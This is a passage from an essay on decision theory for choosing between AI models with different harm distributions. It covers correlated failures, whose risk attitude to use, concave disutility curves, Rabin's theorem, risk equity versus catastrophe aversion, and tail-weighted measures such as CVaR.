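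Sharing responsibility between designers and users does not solve the problem, because designers would have to answer for deaths that follow from users' caution, or users for gambles that make sense only to someone who controls the whole fleet. Cautious users also would not agree to the high-level rule for their own benefit, as they might agree to a rule that prevents traffic jams, because the cases are independent and each user's odds stay the same whatever other people's cars do.

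The high-level description is accurate for a developer who must release one model to everybody. That supports C, but only if the failures are independent.

### When failures come together

The total harm can be predictable even though every copy of a model has the same faults. If the developer knows that exactly 15 of the 1,000 prompts cause severe failures, and users choose their prompts independently, the earlier figures still hold. Failures become correlated when many users ask about the same thing, or when the developer does not know the true failure rate.

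*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put the same 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions to many copies of several models. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, with 0.83 for Mistral and 0.59 for Llama. *N* copies whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

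Two random users of C will usually ask different questions, so the correlation between their harms should be far lower. But a tiny correlation has a large effect over a million queries, because it applies to every pair of them. The variance of C's total is

*n* × 147.75 × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.001 between queries raises the standard deviation for a million queries from about 12,000 to about 385,000. A's total is then only 1.3 standard deviations above C's mean. The million queries have the same relative spread as about 1,000 independent ones.

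The developer's uncertainty about C's true rate of severe failure can produce a correlation of this size by itself. Even if the 1,000 test prompts are a random sample, the true rate may differ from the 1.5% observed. If it were 2%, a test of this size would still find 15 or fewer severe failures about 15% of the time. The true rate applies to every user, so a higher rate than expected raises the harm across all million queries. On a standard Bayesian estimate, this gives the harms to any two users a correlation of about one divided by the number of test prompts. However many users there are, the developer therefore cannot be more certain of C's average harm than the test allows. Uncertainty about which prompts people will send has a similar effect.

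In the most extreme case, all of C's harm comes from one event. Suppose C's 15 bad prompts all concern one kind of emergency, which has a 1.5% chance of happening. If it happens, all million users ask about it. Otherwise, nobody does. Each query still has a 1.5% chance of harm 100, and C's expected total is still 1.5 million, but the actual total is either zero or 100 million.

| How C's failures arise over a million queries | Standard deviation of C's total | Chance that C does more harm than A |
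|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12,155 | Effectively 0 |
| With a correlation of 0.001 | 385,000 | About 10% |
| 10% chance of an event that affects 15% of queries | 4.5 million | 10% |
| 1.5% chance of an event that affects every query | 12.2 million | 1.5% |

(The figure of about 10% for a correlation of 0.001 assumes that the unknown failure rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for uncertain proportions.)

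When one event affects every query, the million queries are equivalent to the original single-query gamble with stakes a million times larger. A risk-neutral developer still prefers C. A developer who squares total harm gets 4 trillion for A and 150 trillion for C, so prefers A by the same ratio as for one query. The choice between the models now depends on the developer's attitude to the spread of total harm, which hardly mattered when queries were independent.

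Thoma's argument that the riskier option almost certainly turns out better should not be carried over to the emergency case, even though C still does less harm than A 98.5% of the time. Samuelson explains why it is a mistake to choose whatever will more probably leave one better off. That rule would recommend a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept. Unlucky results are rare in both Thoma's compound cases and the emergency case, but in Thoma's cases they are not much worse than the cautious option, while in the emergency case they are fifty times worse.

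If the emergency were certain to happen and to involve exactly 1.5% of users, the total harm would be predictable again. Only someone with catastrophe aversion, who minds losses happening all at once, would have a new reason to object.

A developer might try to reduce the risk by using several models, much as Samuelson's insurer takes on more owners. This helps only if the models fail on different occasions. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare, because its failures are correlated. Bommasani and colleagues later introduced a measure of the extent to which separate systems with shared components reject the same people.

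Models from different companies may not fail independently either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar architectures and human-feedback training may be responsible. But these correlations overstate how similar the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

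### Developers, users and third parties

If attitudes to risk matter after all, the developer needs to know whose attitude to use. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, considers this question for AI agents that act on behalf of users. It contrasts agents that copy each user's attitude with ready-made tools whose attitude the developer sets. The report's second paper argues that developers share responsibility for what these systems do, and so have reason to limit the risks users can take.

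Clatterbuck and colleagues base their argument partly on the duty of care that manufacturers owe customers. A developer who does not know how risky a product is may be negligent, and one who knows and does too little may be reckless. They therefore want developers to test systems with different attitudes to risk and tell users how each performed. Users who then choose for themselves take on some of the responsibility.

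Following users' risk attitudes has limits, because other people also bear the risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger is very averse to being late. If the car acts on that aversion, it might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit and make the road more dangerous for everyone else. Similarly, a user who wants help with something dangerous may willingly accept a small chance of a severely harmful response, but the victim has no say. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

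They also think developers' own attitudes should count, because developers may face lawsuits and lose public trust. This reason is weaker than the others. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably come mostly from severe failures, so a company protecting itself would favour A, even over a model that did far less harm in total.

A developer cannot simply pass responsibility to users. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to US investigators, would probably have prevented the crash, and the car alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. The pedestrian, who bore the greatest risk, had not agreed to any of these arrangements.

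### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Developers rarely know how their users feel about risk, and know even less about third parties. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that someone choosing on another person's behalf should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

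Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone else unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Learning that most people would take the risk isn't enough to justify heat if a sizeable minority would refuse it. Tastes are different, since learning that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy an acquaintance chocolate ice cream.

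On this view, a survey showing that most users would accept C's small chance of severe harm would not entitle the developer to impose it on everyone. The developer would have to ask whether a reasonable but very cautious person would refuse it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule treats losses as more important than missed gains without justification. A client whose financial planner is too cautious may lose less money but misses the chance of higher returns, and has grounds to complain. They argue that dismissing this complaint assumes risk aversion from the start. The objection is even stronger when the cautious option also does harm. Every user of A suffers a harm of 2, and almost all of them would have suffered none with C.

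*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reviews the wider debate using a choice much like the one between A and C. One medical treatment costs the patient two years of life for certain, and another has a 10% chance of costing 18 years. Someone choosing for the patient might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, or might have to use a particular one or the patient's own. The review finds no agreement and no conclusive argument. Bovens allows people to be more cautious for others than those others would be for themselves, because the chooser would feel responsible for a bad result. Hecht defends taking risks for people in desperate situations if a gamble might give them a minimally decent life, whereas Jonker thinks vulnerability calls for extra caution. In experiments, people choosing for others are sometimes more cautious and sometimes less, so the results do not settle the question.

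According to the review, the case for following a patient's attitude to risk is much stronger if cautious patients value safety in itself than if caution is only their way of pursuing a longer life. Someone who gambles for patients who value safety in itself takes away something they value, even if the gamble succeeds, whereas a successful gamble gives patients who only want a longer life everything they wanted.

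Buchak's rule covers decisions for one person, and Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows two ways to extend it to a group. The first adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, then applies a cautious attitude to the totals. The second judges each person's prospects with that person's attitude, then combines the judgements. These methods correspond to Thoma's two perspectives. With a million independent queries from a million cautious users, the first method favours C, because C's total harm is almost certainly lower. The second favours A if each user would prefer a certain harm of 2 to a 1.5% chance of harm 100.

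Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes supports the second method. In one example, two people with the same attitude to risk both prefer one lottery to another, although total welfare is the same in both whichever ticket is drawn. Overriding their shared preference would be hard to justify to either of them. But anyone who prefers the first lottery must care about something besides how good the outcomes are, so this method conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Pettigrew replies that the attitude to risk used in the calculation must be justifiable to people, but each resulting choice need not be. Mogensen finds it implausible that respect for people requires only this, since both people would object to the choice itself.

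Buchak uses the rule to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and this argument has drawn separate criticism. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that it leads to choices that violate everyone's preferences and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects two of the argument's assumptions, including that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) again defended a close connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits and burdens among many, and set out several possible principles for known and unknown risk attitudes.

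A developer could avoid some of this dispute by offering both A and C and explaining clearly how each one fails. Users' choices would then give some evidence of their attitudes to risk, and under Buchak's rule, the developer should respect those attitudes. The rule would still require caution on behalf of third parties, who cannot choose which model other people use.

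## The case for and against concave utility over harms

The choice between A and C depends on how much worse a harm of 100 is than a harm of 2. C causes one harm of 100 for every 66.7 prompts, while A causes a harm of 2 on every prompt. A developer should therefore prefer A if a harm of 100 is more than 66.7 times as bad as a harm of 2, and C if it is less. By the scores alone, it is 50 times as bad, so a developer who chooses A needs a reason to give severe harm about a third more weight than its score.

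### What the curve applies to

Utility can be concave in the harm score of a response, in the total harm to one person, or in the total harm to society. These options give different results when one person receives several responses or when a model harms several people. The table shows squared harm at each level for three cases, each with scores that add up to 100.

| | Each response squared | Each person's total squared | Society's total squared |
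|---|---|---|---|
| One person gets one response with harm 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One person gets 50 responses with harm 2 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 people get one response each with harm 2 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |

Harm can be squared per response, per person or across society, and each choice needs its own argument. Suppose a single severe failure does as much harm as 50 slight harms combined. Someone who squares the harm from each response thinks that 50 slight harms to one user are far better than the severe failure. Someone who squares each person's total thinks they are equally bad, but would much rather spread the slight harms over 50 users. Someone who squares society's total is indifferent to who suffers the harm and how it is divided.

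### Scores that understate severe harm

Scores at the top of the scale may be too low. A grader might give 100 both to a response that puts someone in hospital for a night and to one that leads to a death, because the scale goes no higher. If responses scored at 100 really caused an average harm of 140, C's mean would be 2.1, and even a risk-neutral developer would choose A. This adjustment corrects the scale and doesn't depend on the developer's attitude to risk. Evidence about what happens to users could show whether the scores are too low. It could also show that graders exaggerate, since a response can be shocking to read without changing what anyone does.

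Two steps on a scale can be the same size without being equally important. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, replying to researchers who average the results of surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Those researchers argue that people treat a move from 3 to 4 as the same size as a move from 8 to 9.

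In one study, 300 people in the UK were given descriptions of five lives, ranging from one with a job the person loves and a close family to one of isolation and physical illness. To measure how much each step between these lives mattered to them, the study had them imagine a medical decision and choose between one of the lives for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. Most had concave utility, so a fall near the bottom of the scale mattered more to them than an equal fall near the top.

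People may refuse a gamble because the bad outcome is very bad or because they dislike gambling, and choices between gambles mix these two reasons. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study by Peasgood and others that instead asked how much time people would trade for a better life. That study also found concave utility, but the curve was only mildly concave. Some of the concavity therefore seems to reflect how bad the worst lives are.

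### Priority to the worse off

Even if the scores are right, it may matter who suffers the harm. Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, developed the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but on Parfit's view the poor person's gain matters more even when both would gain the same amount of wellbeing. The lecture *Equality or Priority?* contrasts utilitarians, who always aim for the greatest sum of benefits, with egalitarians, who sometimes accept a smaller sum for a better distribution. A developer who chooses A over C likewise accepts a larger sum of harm for a better distribution.

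The economist Anthony Atkinson's measure of inequality, from 1970, shows how large this sacrifice can be. Atkinson asked what equal income for everyone would be just as good as the actual, unequal incomes. The more a society dislikes inequality, the further this figure falls below the average income. For harm, the figure rises above the average instead. If the disutility of harm *h* is *h* to the power *g*, the equivalent equal harm is

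(mean of *h*^*g*)^(1/*g*)

Suppose we raise harms to the power *g* before averaging them, then find the constant harm per prompt that would be as bad as each model's actual harms. For Model A, this constant harm is always 2. For Model C, if each user sends one query, it is 1.5 when *g* is 1, 3.0 when *g* is 1.2, and 12.2 when *g* is 2. Someone who squares harms would thus accept a harm of up to 12.2 on every prompt to avoid C's 15 severe failures in 1,000.

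This calculation is a simplification, because Parfit's view concerns how well off people are, while harm scores measure how much they lose. Suppose that all users start with the same wellbeing, measured in the same units as harm, and that the moral weight of a unit is inversely proportional to a person's wellbeing. A is then better only if users start with less than about 217 units, which means a severe failure takes away more than about 46% of their wellbeing. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square of wellbeing, a loss of about a quarter is enough. Priority to the worse off therefore supports A if severe failures, which score 100, kill or ruin people, but not if they only cause a bad week.

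The choice also depends on who is affected by the failures. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice was less safe for highly vulnerable users. The case for A is stronger if the prompts on which C fails come mainly from people who are already badly off, and weaker if they come mainly from people who are doing well. Developers can't tell which is true from harm scores that don't account for users' circumstances.

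Public opinion gives this argument some support. Participants in the UK experiment also chose between ways of distributing life satisfaction across society, and they were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, whatever their politics. But philosophers dispute the view. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defends the principle behind it but concludes that the view fails.

A developer can give priority to the worse off without having to avoid harms that come all at once. Rheinberger and Treich compare two prospects for a pair of people. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die, and in the second, it decides which of them dies. A planner who applies a concave function to each person's welfare and adds up the results ranks the two prospects equally, because the expected number of deaths is one in both.

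A planner who uses Atkinson's method can even prefer the prospect in which both people might die. If death counts as a harm of 100 and *g* is 2, the equivalent equal harm is 100 when both die and 0 when both live, so the coin flip averages 50. When exactly one person dies, the equivalent equal harm is 70.7, whoever it is. The planner prefers the joint gamble because both people share the same fate however the coin lands.

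### Pure risk aversion and double counting

Pure risk aversion, the dislike of spread in itself, is hard to justify for a million independent queries, as the earlier calculation showed. It is easier to justify when failures tend to happen together, or when the developer is choosing on behalf of cautious users who will each send only a few queries.

All three reasons bend the curve the same way, so a developer can easily count one of them twice. Suppose a developer raises the scores to the power 1.2 three times, once because the scores understate severe harm, once to give priority to the worse off, and once for risk aversion. The exponents multiply to 1.73, so a harm of 100 counts about 860 times as much as a harm of 2, compared with 109 times for a single correction. Three corrections are legitimate if there are three separate reasons. But if the severities came from asking people how many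 slight harms are as bad as a severe one, the answers may already include the first two corrections. Utilities estimated from gambles, like those of Cooper and colleagues, already include risk aversion.

### Half a million extra units of harm

The obvious objection to choosing A is that it does more total harm. Over a million queries from a million users, A does 500,000 more units of harm than C. It spares 15,000 people 98 units each, but does 2 units of harm to each of the 985,000 people whom C would not have harmed. A therefore adds 1.34 units of slight harm for every unit of severe harm it avoids.

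Defenders of A can reply that no single person suffers those 500,000 units. No one would lose more than 2 units from the choice of A, while some people would lose 98 from the choice of C. On this view, small losses to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a large loss to one. But someone who refuses to add them up would also choose A over a model with one severe failure in a million queries, which is hard to accept. A more moderate defender can say that it is reasonable to accept 1.34 units of slight harm for each unit of severe harm avoided. If the alternative had one severe failure in 1,000 prompts, that ratio would rise to about 20, and far fewer people would accept it.

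### If every life counts equally

If the severe failures are deaths and each death is equally bad, disutility is linear in the number of deaths, so 100 deaths are 100 times as bad as one. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) writes in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that many people find risk aversion over deaths morally repugnant because it implies that a life is worth more when lost alongside others than when lost alone. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Bayer quotes, conclude that public officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as they can.

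This is a good argument against concavity in the total harm to society, but not against concavity in the harm to one person. A developer can hold both that all deaths are equally bad and that a death is much more than 50 times as bad as an injury scored at one-fiftieth of a death.

Some people defend concavity in the total as well. Rheinberger and Treich discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic) tests whether deaths that happen all at once reduce the population more over time than the same number spread out. If they do, the additional losses are further harms, and a developer can add them to the total without making utility concave.

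Linnerooth-Bayer instead replies that people care about more than their chance of survival. They may also care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it and whether its benefits go to someone else. No one consistently follows the rule of saving as many lives as possible, since almost any public or private spending could have gone towards extending lives instead.

### Rabin's theorem

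In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem that raises a harder problem. Rabin considered someone who would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth. For this person, the next $110 must be worth less than the last $100, so each dollar gained is worth, on average, less than 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. If utility is concave, the value of an extra dollar must then fall by at least an eleventh with every additional $210 of wealth. This decline is so fast that the person would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

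The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a developer prefers A to C for the next query, however much harm the model has already done. The next 100 units of harm must then count, on average, at least a third more per unit than the first two of them. If the disutility curve is convex, the weight of a unit therefore grows by at least a third with every 100 units of total harm. After 100 severe failures, one more unit would count at least three trillion times as much as the first. This holds for every convex curve, not just the exponential one considered earlier. Nobody has an attitude like that, so nobody should defend A on the ground that total harm matters more and more as it grows.

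The theorem has no such consequence if the developer applies the curve to each response separately, because each harm is then measured from zero. Cox and Sadiraj defended expected utility theory against Rabin in a similar way, arguing that the problem arises when utility depends on wealth but not when it depends on income (Schechter 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). For harm, this defence is least convincing when one person sends many queries. Someone who sends ten a day for a year can expect about 55 severe failures from C or 3,650 slight harms from A, and scoring each response separately ignores that they all happen to the same person.

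*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility theory, so abandoning that theory doesn't avoid the problem.

### Harm that a filter could catch

Concentrated harm may also be easier to remove. If C's 15 failures all concern one subject, a filter for that subject could block most of them. A's harm occurs on every prompt, so a filter could remove it only by blocking every response. Catching just five of C's failures would lower C's mean harm from 1.5 to 1. A harm of 100 would then have to be more than 100 times as bad as a harm of 2 for A to be the better model.

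The advantage may be smaller in practice than in a test. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a filter built around 15 test prompts could miss the same requests worded differently. People who want harmful responses can also search for the failures and reuse any they find before the developer does. In any case, a filter changes how much harm users suffer, not how bad a given harm is, so the developer should test C with the filter on and compare the new distribution with A's, rather than choose a gentler curve in the hope that a filter will work.

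### Sharing risk equally

Many people want both to share risks equally and to avoid catastrophes. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that these two aims conflict if utility depends only on the number of deaths.

Two people are enough to show why. Suppose that one of them is certain to die and the other is safe, so there will be exactly one death. Sharing the risk gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. There is then a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two. The expected number of deaths is still one. Let *u*(*n*) be the utility of *n* deaths. Anyone who prefers to share the risk must think that

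¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1), or equivalently *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1)

In other words, the second death must lower utility by less than the first, which is a risk-seeking attitude to the number of deaths and the opposite of catastrophe aversion. The same thing happens whenever someone moves two independent risks closer together without changing their sum, because this raises the chance that both people die. That chance is the product of the two risks, and for a given sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal.

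With 100 people, the choice is between one certain death and an independent risk of 1 in 100 for each person. The independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies, but also a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Someone who wants to share risk equally should choose the independent risks, and someone averse to catastrophes should choose the certain death.

A developer faces this conflict when choosing between the even and uneven models described earlier. Suppose 1,000 users each send a different prompt. The uneven model harms exactly 20 of them. The even model treats all users alike because every prompt has a 2% chance of harm. It also harms 20 users on average, but has about a 2% chance of harming 30 or more. A developer who chooses the even model out of fairness therefore accepts less certainty about how many users will be harmed.

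In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked members of the public to choose between one certain death and independent risks. Most were averse to catastrophes. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents preferred to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test in 1988, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If everyone got a low dose, each would have a 10% chance of dying. If half got a double dose, their risk would fall to 5%, while the others' would stay at 15%. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses, even though this makes the number of deaths slightly more variable.

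### Ways out of the conflict

Keeney's result assumes that only the number of deaths matters. Linnerooth-Bayer rejects this, arguing that people may reasonably care how a risk arises as well as how many it kills. Someone could then prefer independent risks to both a risk concentrated on two people and a single event that might kill everyone. These preferences violate expected utility theory if only the number of deaths counts, but Linnerooth-Bayer sees this as a reason to doubt that the theory is the right standard of rationality here.

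Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give the example of four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. They can draw lots for places, or they can all climb in and take a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way, so the two plans are equally fair, but only overloading the lifeboat could kill all four.

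In the other example, a hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with 50 residents, and the government can use its emergency budget either to protect one city completely or to halve the risk to both. Halving the risk to both is fairer because it shares the risk equally. It also doesn't change the chance that 50 people die, because the residents of each city live or die together and so their risks are not independent.

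Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out when Keeney's conflict still holds for risks like these. They start with two people whose independent risks of death are 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. They then equalise the risks at 3/8 each. If the two people always die together, the chance of two deaths rises to 3/8. If they never die together, it falls to zero, and the outcome is both fairer and less catastrophic. In this example, equalising the risks makes two deaths more likely when the correlation between the deaths is above about −0.07, and less likely when it is below that.

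For two people, the conflict always remains if the correlation between their risks stays the same or rises. This doesn't always hold for larger groups. Bernard and colleagues found a case with three people in which the fairer distribution was not more catastrophic by their definition, even though every pair of risks was uncorrelated both before and after the change.

They also warn that new technology can make risks both more equal and more correlated. A better navigation system could reduce the differences between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. Similarly, a language model that gives everyone the same quality of advice could fail for many users at once. A developer who wants fairness without a greater risk of catastrophe therefore needs both to equalize users' chances of harm and to make failures unlikely to happen together.

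### Whether people's own attitudes have authority

Prospect theory holds that most people are risk-seeking over losses, so a developer might ask why utility over harms should be concave. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices that involve deaths. In 13 of them, people accepted the more catastrophic option, three found catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. One of the three that found aversion was about nuclear accidents, which people particularly dread, and another came from 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking of their own duties.

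One of the listed studies, on road safety preferences, estimated a power curve with an exponent of 0.84. On that curve, a harm of 100 is only about 27 times as bad as a harm of 2. A developer who applied the curve to harm scores would choose a model with up to 37 severe failures per 1,000 prompts over A, although at 37 failures that model does nearly twice as much harm.

How much weight these choices deserve depends on the reasons behind them. Some of the risk-seeking comes from wording, as in the disease problem described earlier. When a later version mentioned both lives saved and deaths, 43% of subjects chose the certain outcome, about midway between the results for the two original wordings. Since the outcomes were the same each time, at least some subjects were responding to the wording, which should not matter. Psychologists also suggest that people become numb to large numbers and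 cannot feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000, which would explain the choices without justifying them.

Fairness is a better reason. Keller and Sarin asked their subjects which option they preferred and which was fairer, and the answers were almost perfectly correlated. Many people who seem to like risk may instead dislike condemning particular individuals. A developer can respect that concern by checking how a model's failures are distributed across groups of users, without treating a second severe harm as less bad than the first.

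Cooper and colleagues describe prospect theory as mainly an account of how people choose, and expected utility theory as an account of how they should. Some economists use prospect theory to correct people's choices for bias. Cooper and colleagues think this is delicate in a democracy, because it is bold to claim that a statistical model can identify voters' preferences better than the voters can.

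Cooper and colleagues' results support concave utility, while most of the surveys about deaths are evidence against it. These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Cooper and colleagues asked how bad it is for a life to go badly, and the surveys measured how bad respondents think it is for many people to die together. Someone can want strong protection against severe harm to any one person without wanting to make further sacrifices to stop such harms from coinciding.

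### Choosing a curve

Two families of curves cover most practical needs. Power disutility is *h*^*g*, where *g* is 1 for risk neutrality and higher for risk aversion. Exponential disutility is *e*^(*kh*) − 1, where a higher *k* means more risk aversion and the curve approaches a straight line as *k* approaches zero. To find the break-even curvature, the developer sets the two models' expected disutilities equal. For A and C with power disutility, this gives

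2^*g* = 0.015 × 100^*g*, so *g* = ln(66.7)/ln(50), or about 1.07

With exponential disutility, the models tie when *k* is about 0.0056. The table shows the value of *k* at which A ties with models that have different numbers of severe failures and no other harm.

| Severe failures per 1,000 prompts | How many times as bad as harm 2 harm 100 must be for a tie | Break-even *g* | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
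| 20 (Model B) | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 (Model C) | 66.7 | 1.07 | 0.0056 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.18 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.35 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.77 | 0.046 |

Squaring the harms ranks A ahead of every other model in the table, including one that does a twentieth of A's total harm. A developer who squares harms out of habit may not intend this ranking.

Changing the units of harm doesn't affect how a power curve ranks models, but an exponential curve needs a new *k* to keep the same ranking. Adding the same harm to every response can change a power curve's ranking but not an exponential curve's. For example, if both A and C did a further harm of 10 on every prompt, the break-even *g* would rise from 1.07 to 1.18, while the break-even *k* would stay the same.

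Power curves with *g* between 1 and 2 also bend less as harm grows, which is wrong for someone who particularly fears rare severe harm. The frequent-harm and rare-harm models described earlier have the same mean and variance. With *g* at 1.5, expected disutility is 26.2 for the frequent-harm model and 22.8 for the rare-harm model, so the rare-harm model ranks better. Every exponential curve with a positive *k* reverses this ranking.

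A developer can decide how sharply the curve should bend by asking people how many users would have to suffer a harm of 2 before it was as bad as one user suffering a harm of 100. An answer above 67 favours A. Questions about intermediate harms are also useful, because two curves that agree at 2 and 100 can disagree at 50. The wording should match the reason for the curve, because a question about different people measures priority to the worse off as well as severity, while a question about one person's gamble measures that person's attitude to risk.

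Some safety regulators already choose a curvature for deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe a rule, used in several European countries, that limits how often accidents of each size may happen. A regulator is neutral about catastrophes if it allows accidents that kill at least 100 people exactly a tenth as often as those that kill at least ten, and averse to catastrophes if it allows them less often than that. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory.

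### Reporting the result

A break-even figure is more useful than a ranking because readers can compare it with their own views. The developer should give it as a ratio of harms as well as an exponent, since few people have an opinion about exponents, and should include a margin of error. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample, C's 15 severe failures are compatible with a true rate between about 0.84% and 2.5%. The break-even exponent could therefore be between 0.95 and 1.22, even if A's harm is known exactly. At the low end of that range, C does more harm than A on average, so a risk-neutral developer would choose A too.

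People who disagree about the right disutility curve may still agree on limits on risk aversion. Meyer's 1977 method can use an upper bound as well as a lower one. For harm, the measure of risk aversion is *d*″(*h*)/*d*′(*h*), how fast the disutility curve steepens relative to its slope. On an exponential curve it always equals *k*. The method searches all the curves within the bounds for the one least favourable to the proposed winner. If the proposed winner still does at least as well as the other model on that curve, the ranking holds for everyone whose curve is within the bounds.

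A and C are easy to compare because A's harm never varies. A ranks first for everyone if they all put the measure at 0.0056 or higher at every level of harm, and C ranks first if they all put it below 0.0056 at every level. Bounds of 0.002 and 0.01 would not rank the two, so the developer would have to narrow the bounds or choose between the people who disagree.

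## Rules that give extra weight to the worst prompts

A disutility curve changes how much each unit of harm counts. Another family of rules keeps the harm scores as they are and gives more weight to the prompts where a model does worst. A developer who uses these rules has to decide how much weight to give the worst prompts, but doesn't have to judge how much worse a harm of 100 is than a harm of 2.

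### Averages over the worst prompts

The simplest of these rules is CVaR, which Abhishek and colleagues used to compare 11 models. The developer chooses a percentage and averages the harm over that percentage of prompts, starting from the worst. At 5%, which is the worst 50 of the 1,000 prompts, the averages are 2 for Model A, 40 for Model B and 30 for Model C.

A has a lower average than C at any share below 75%. The last column of the table shows the number of severe failures per 1,000 prompts at which a model with no other harm would match A.

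| Prompts averaged | Model A | Model B | Model C | Severe failures for a tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Worst 50% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Worst 5% | 2 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 |

The common choice of 5% is therefore very cautious. It ranks A above a model with two severe failures per 1,000 prompts, even though that model does a tenth of A's total harm.

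The exact definition of CVaR, also called expected shortfall, matters when many scores are equal. Suppose a developer finds the harm level at the 95th percentile and averages every response at or above it. For C that level is 0, so the average covers all 1,000 prompts and comes to 1.5, which is better than A's score. If the developer averages only the responses strictly above that level, B and C both score 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions of expected shortfall and point out that most agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Averaging over exactly the worst 5% of prompts, including harmless ones if needed to reach 5%, avoids the problem.

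An equivalent formula, which appears in *DORO* (2021), a paper on training models to do well on small groups, uses the average excess from the test for second-order dominance:

average over worst share *s* = minimum over *t* of [*t* + (average excess above *t*)/*s*]

For C at 5%, the minimum is at *t* = 0 and equals 1.5/0.05, or 30.

CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) describes two weaknesses of CVaR. CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so a developer could fix the other 950 of A's 1,000 responses without changing its worst-5% average. It also weights everything inside the tail equally, so it is risk-neutral there. A model that does harm 30 on each of 50 prompts and none elsewhere scores 30, the same as C, even though C's harm is more spread out and has the same mean.

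Spectral risk measures can avoid both weaknesses. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, represents each measure by a "risk aversion function", which sets the weight at each position in the sorted list. The weights add up to 1 and never fall as harm rises. With linear weights, for example, the worst prompt gets twice the average weight, the median prompt gets the average, and the best prompt gets almost none. With these weights, A scores 2, B 3.96 and C 2.98.

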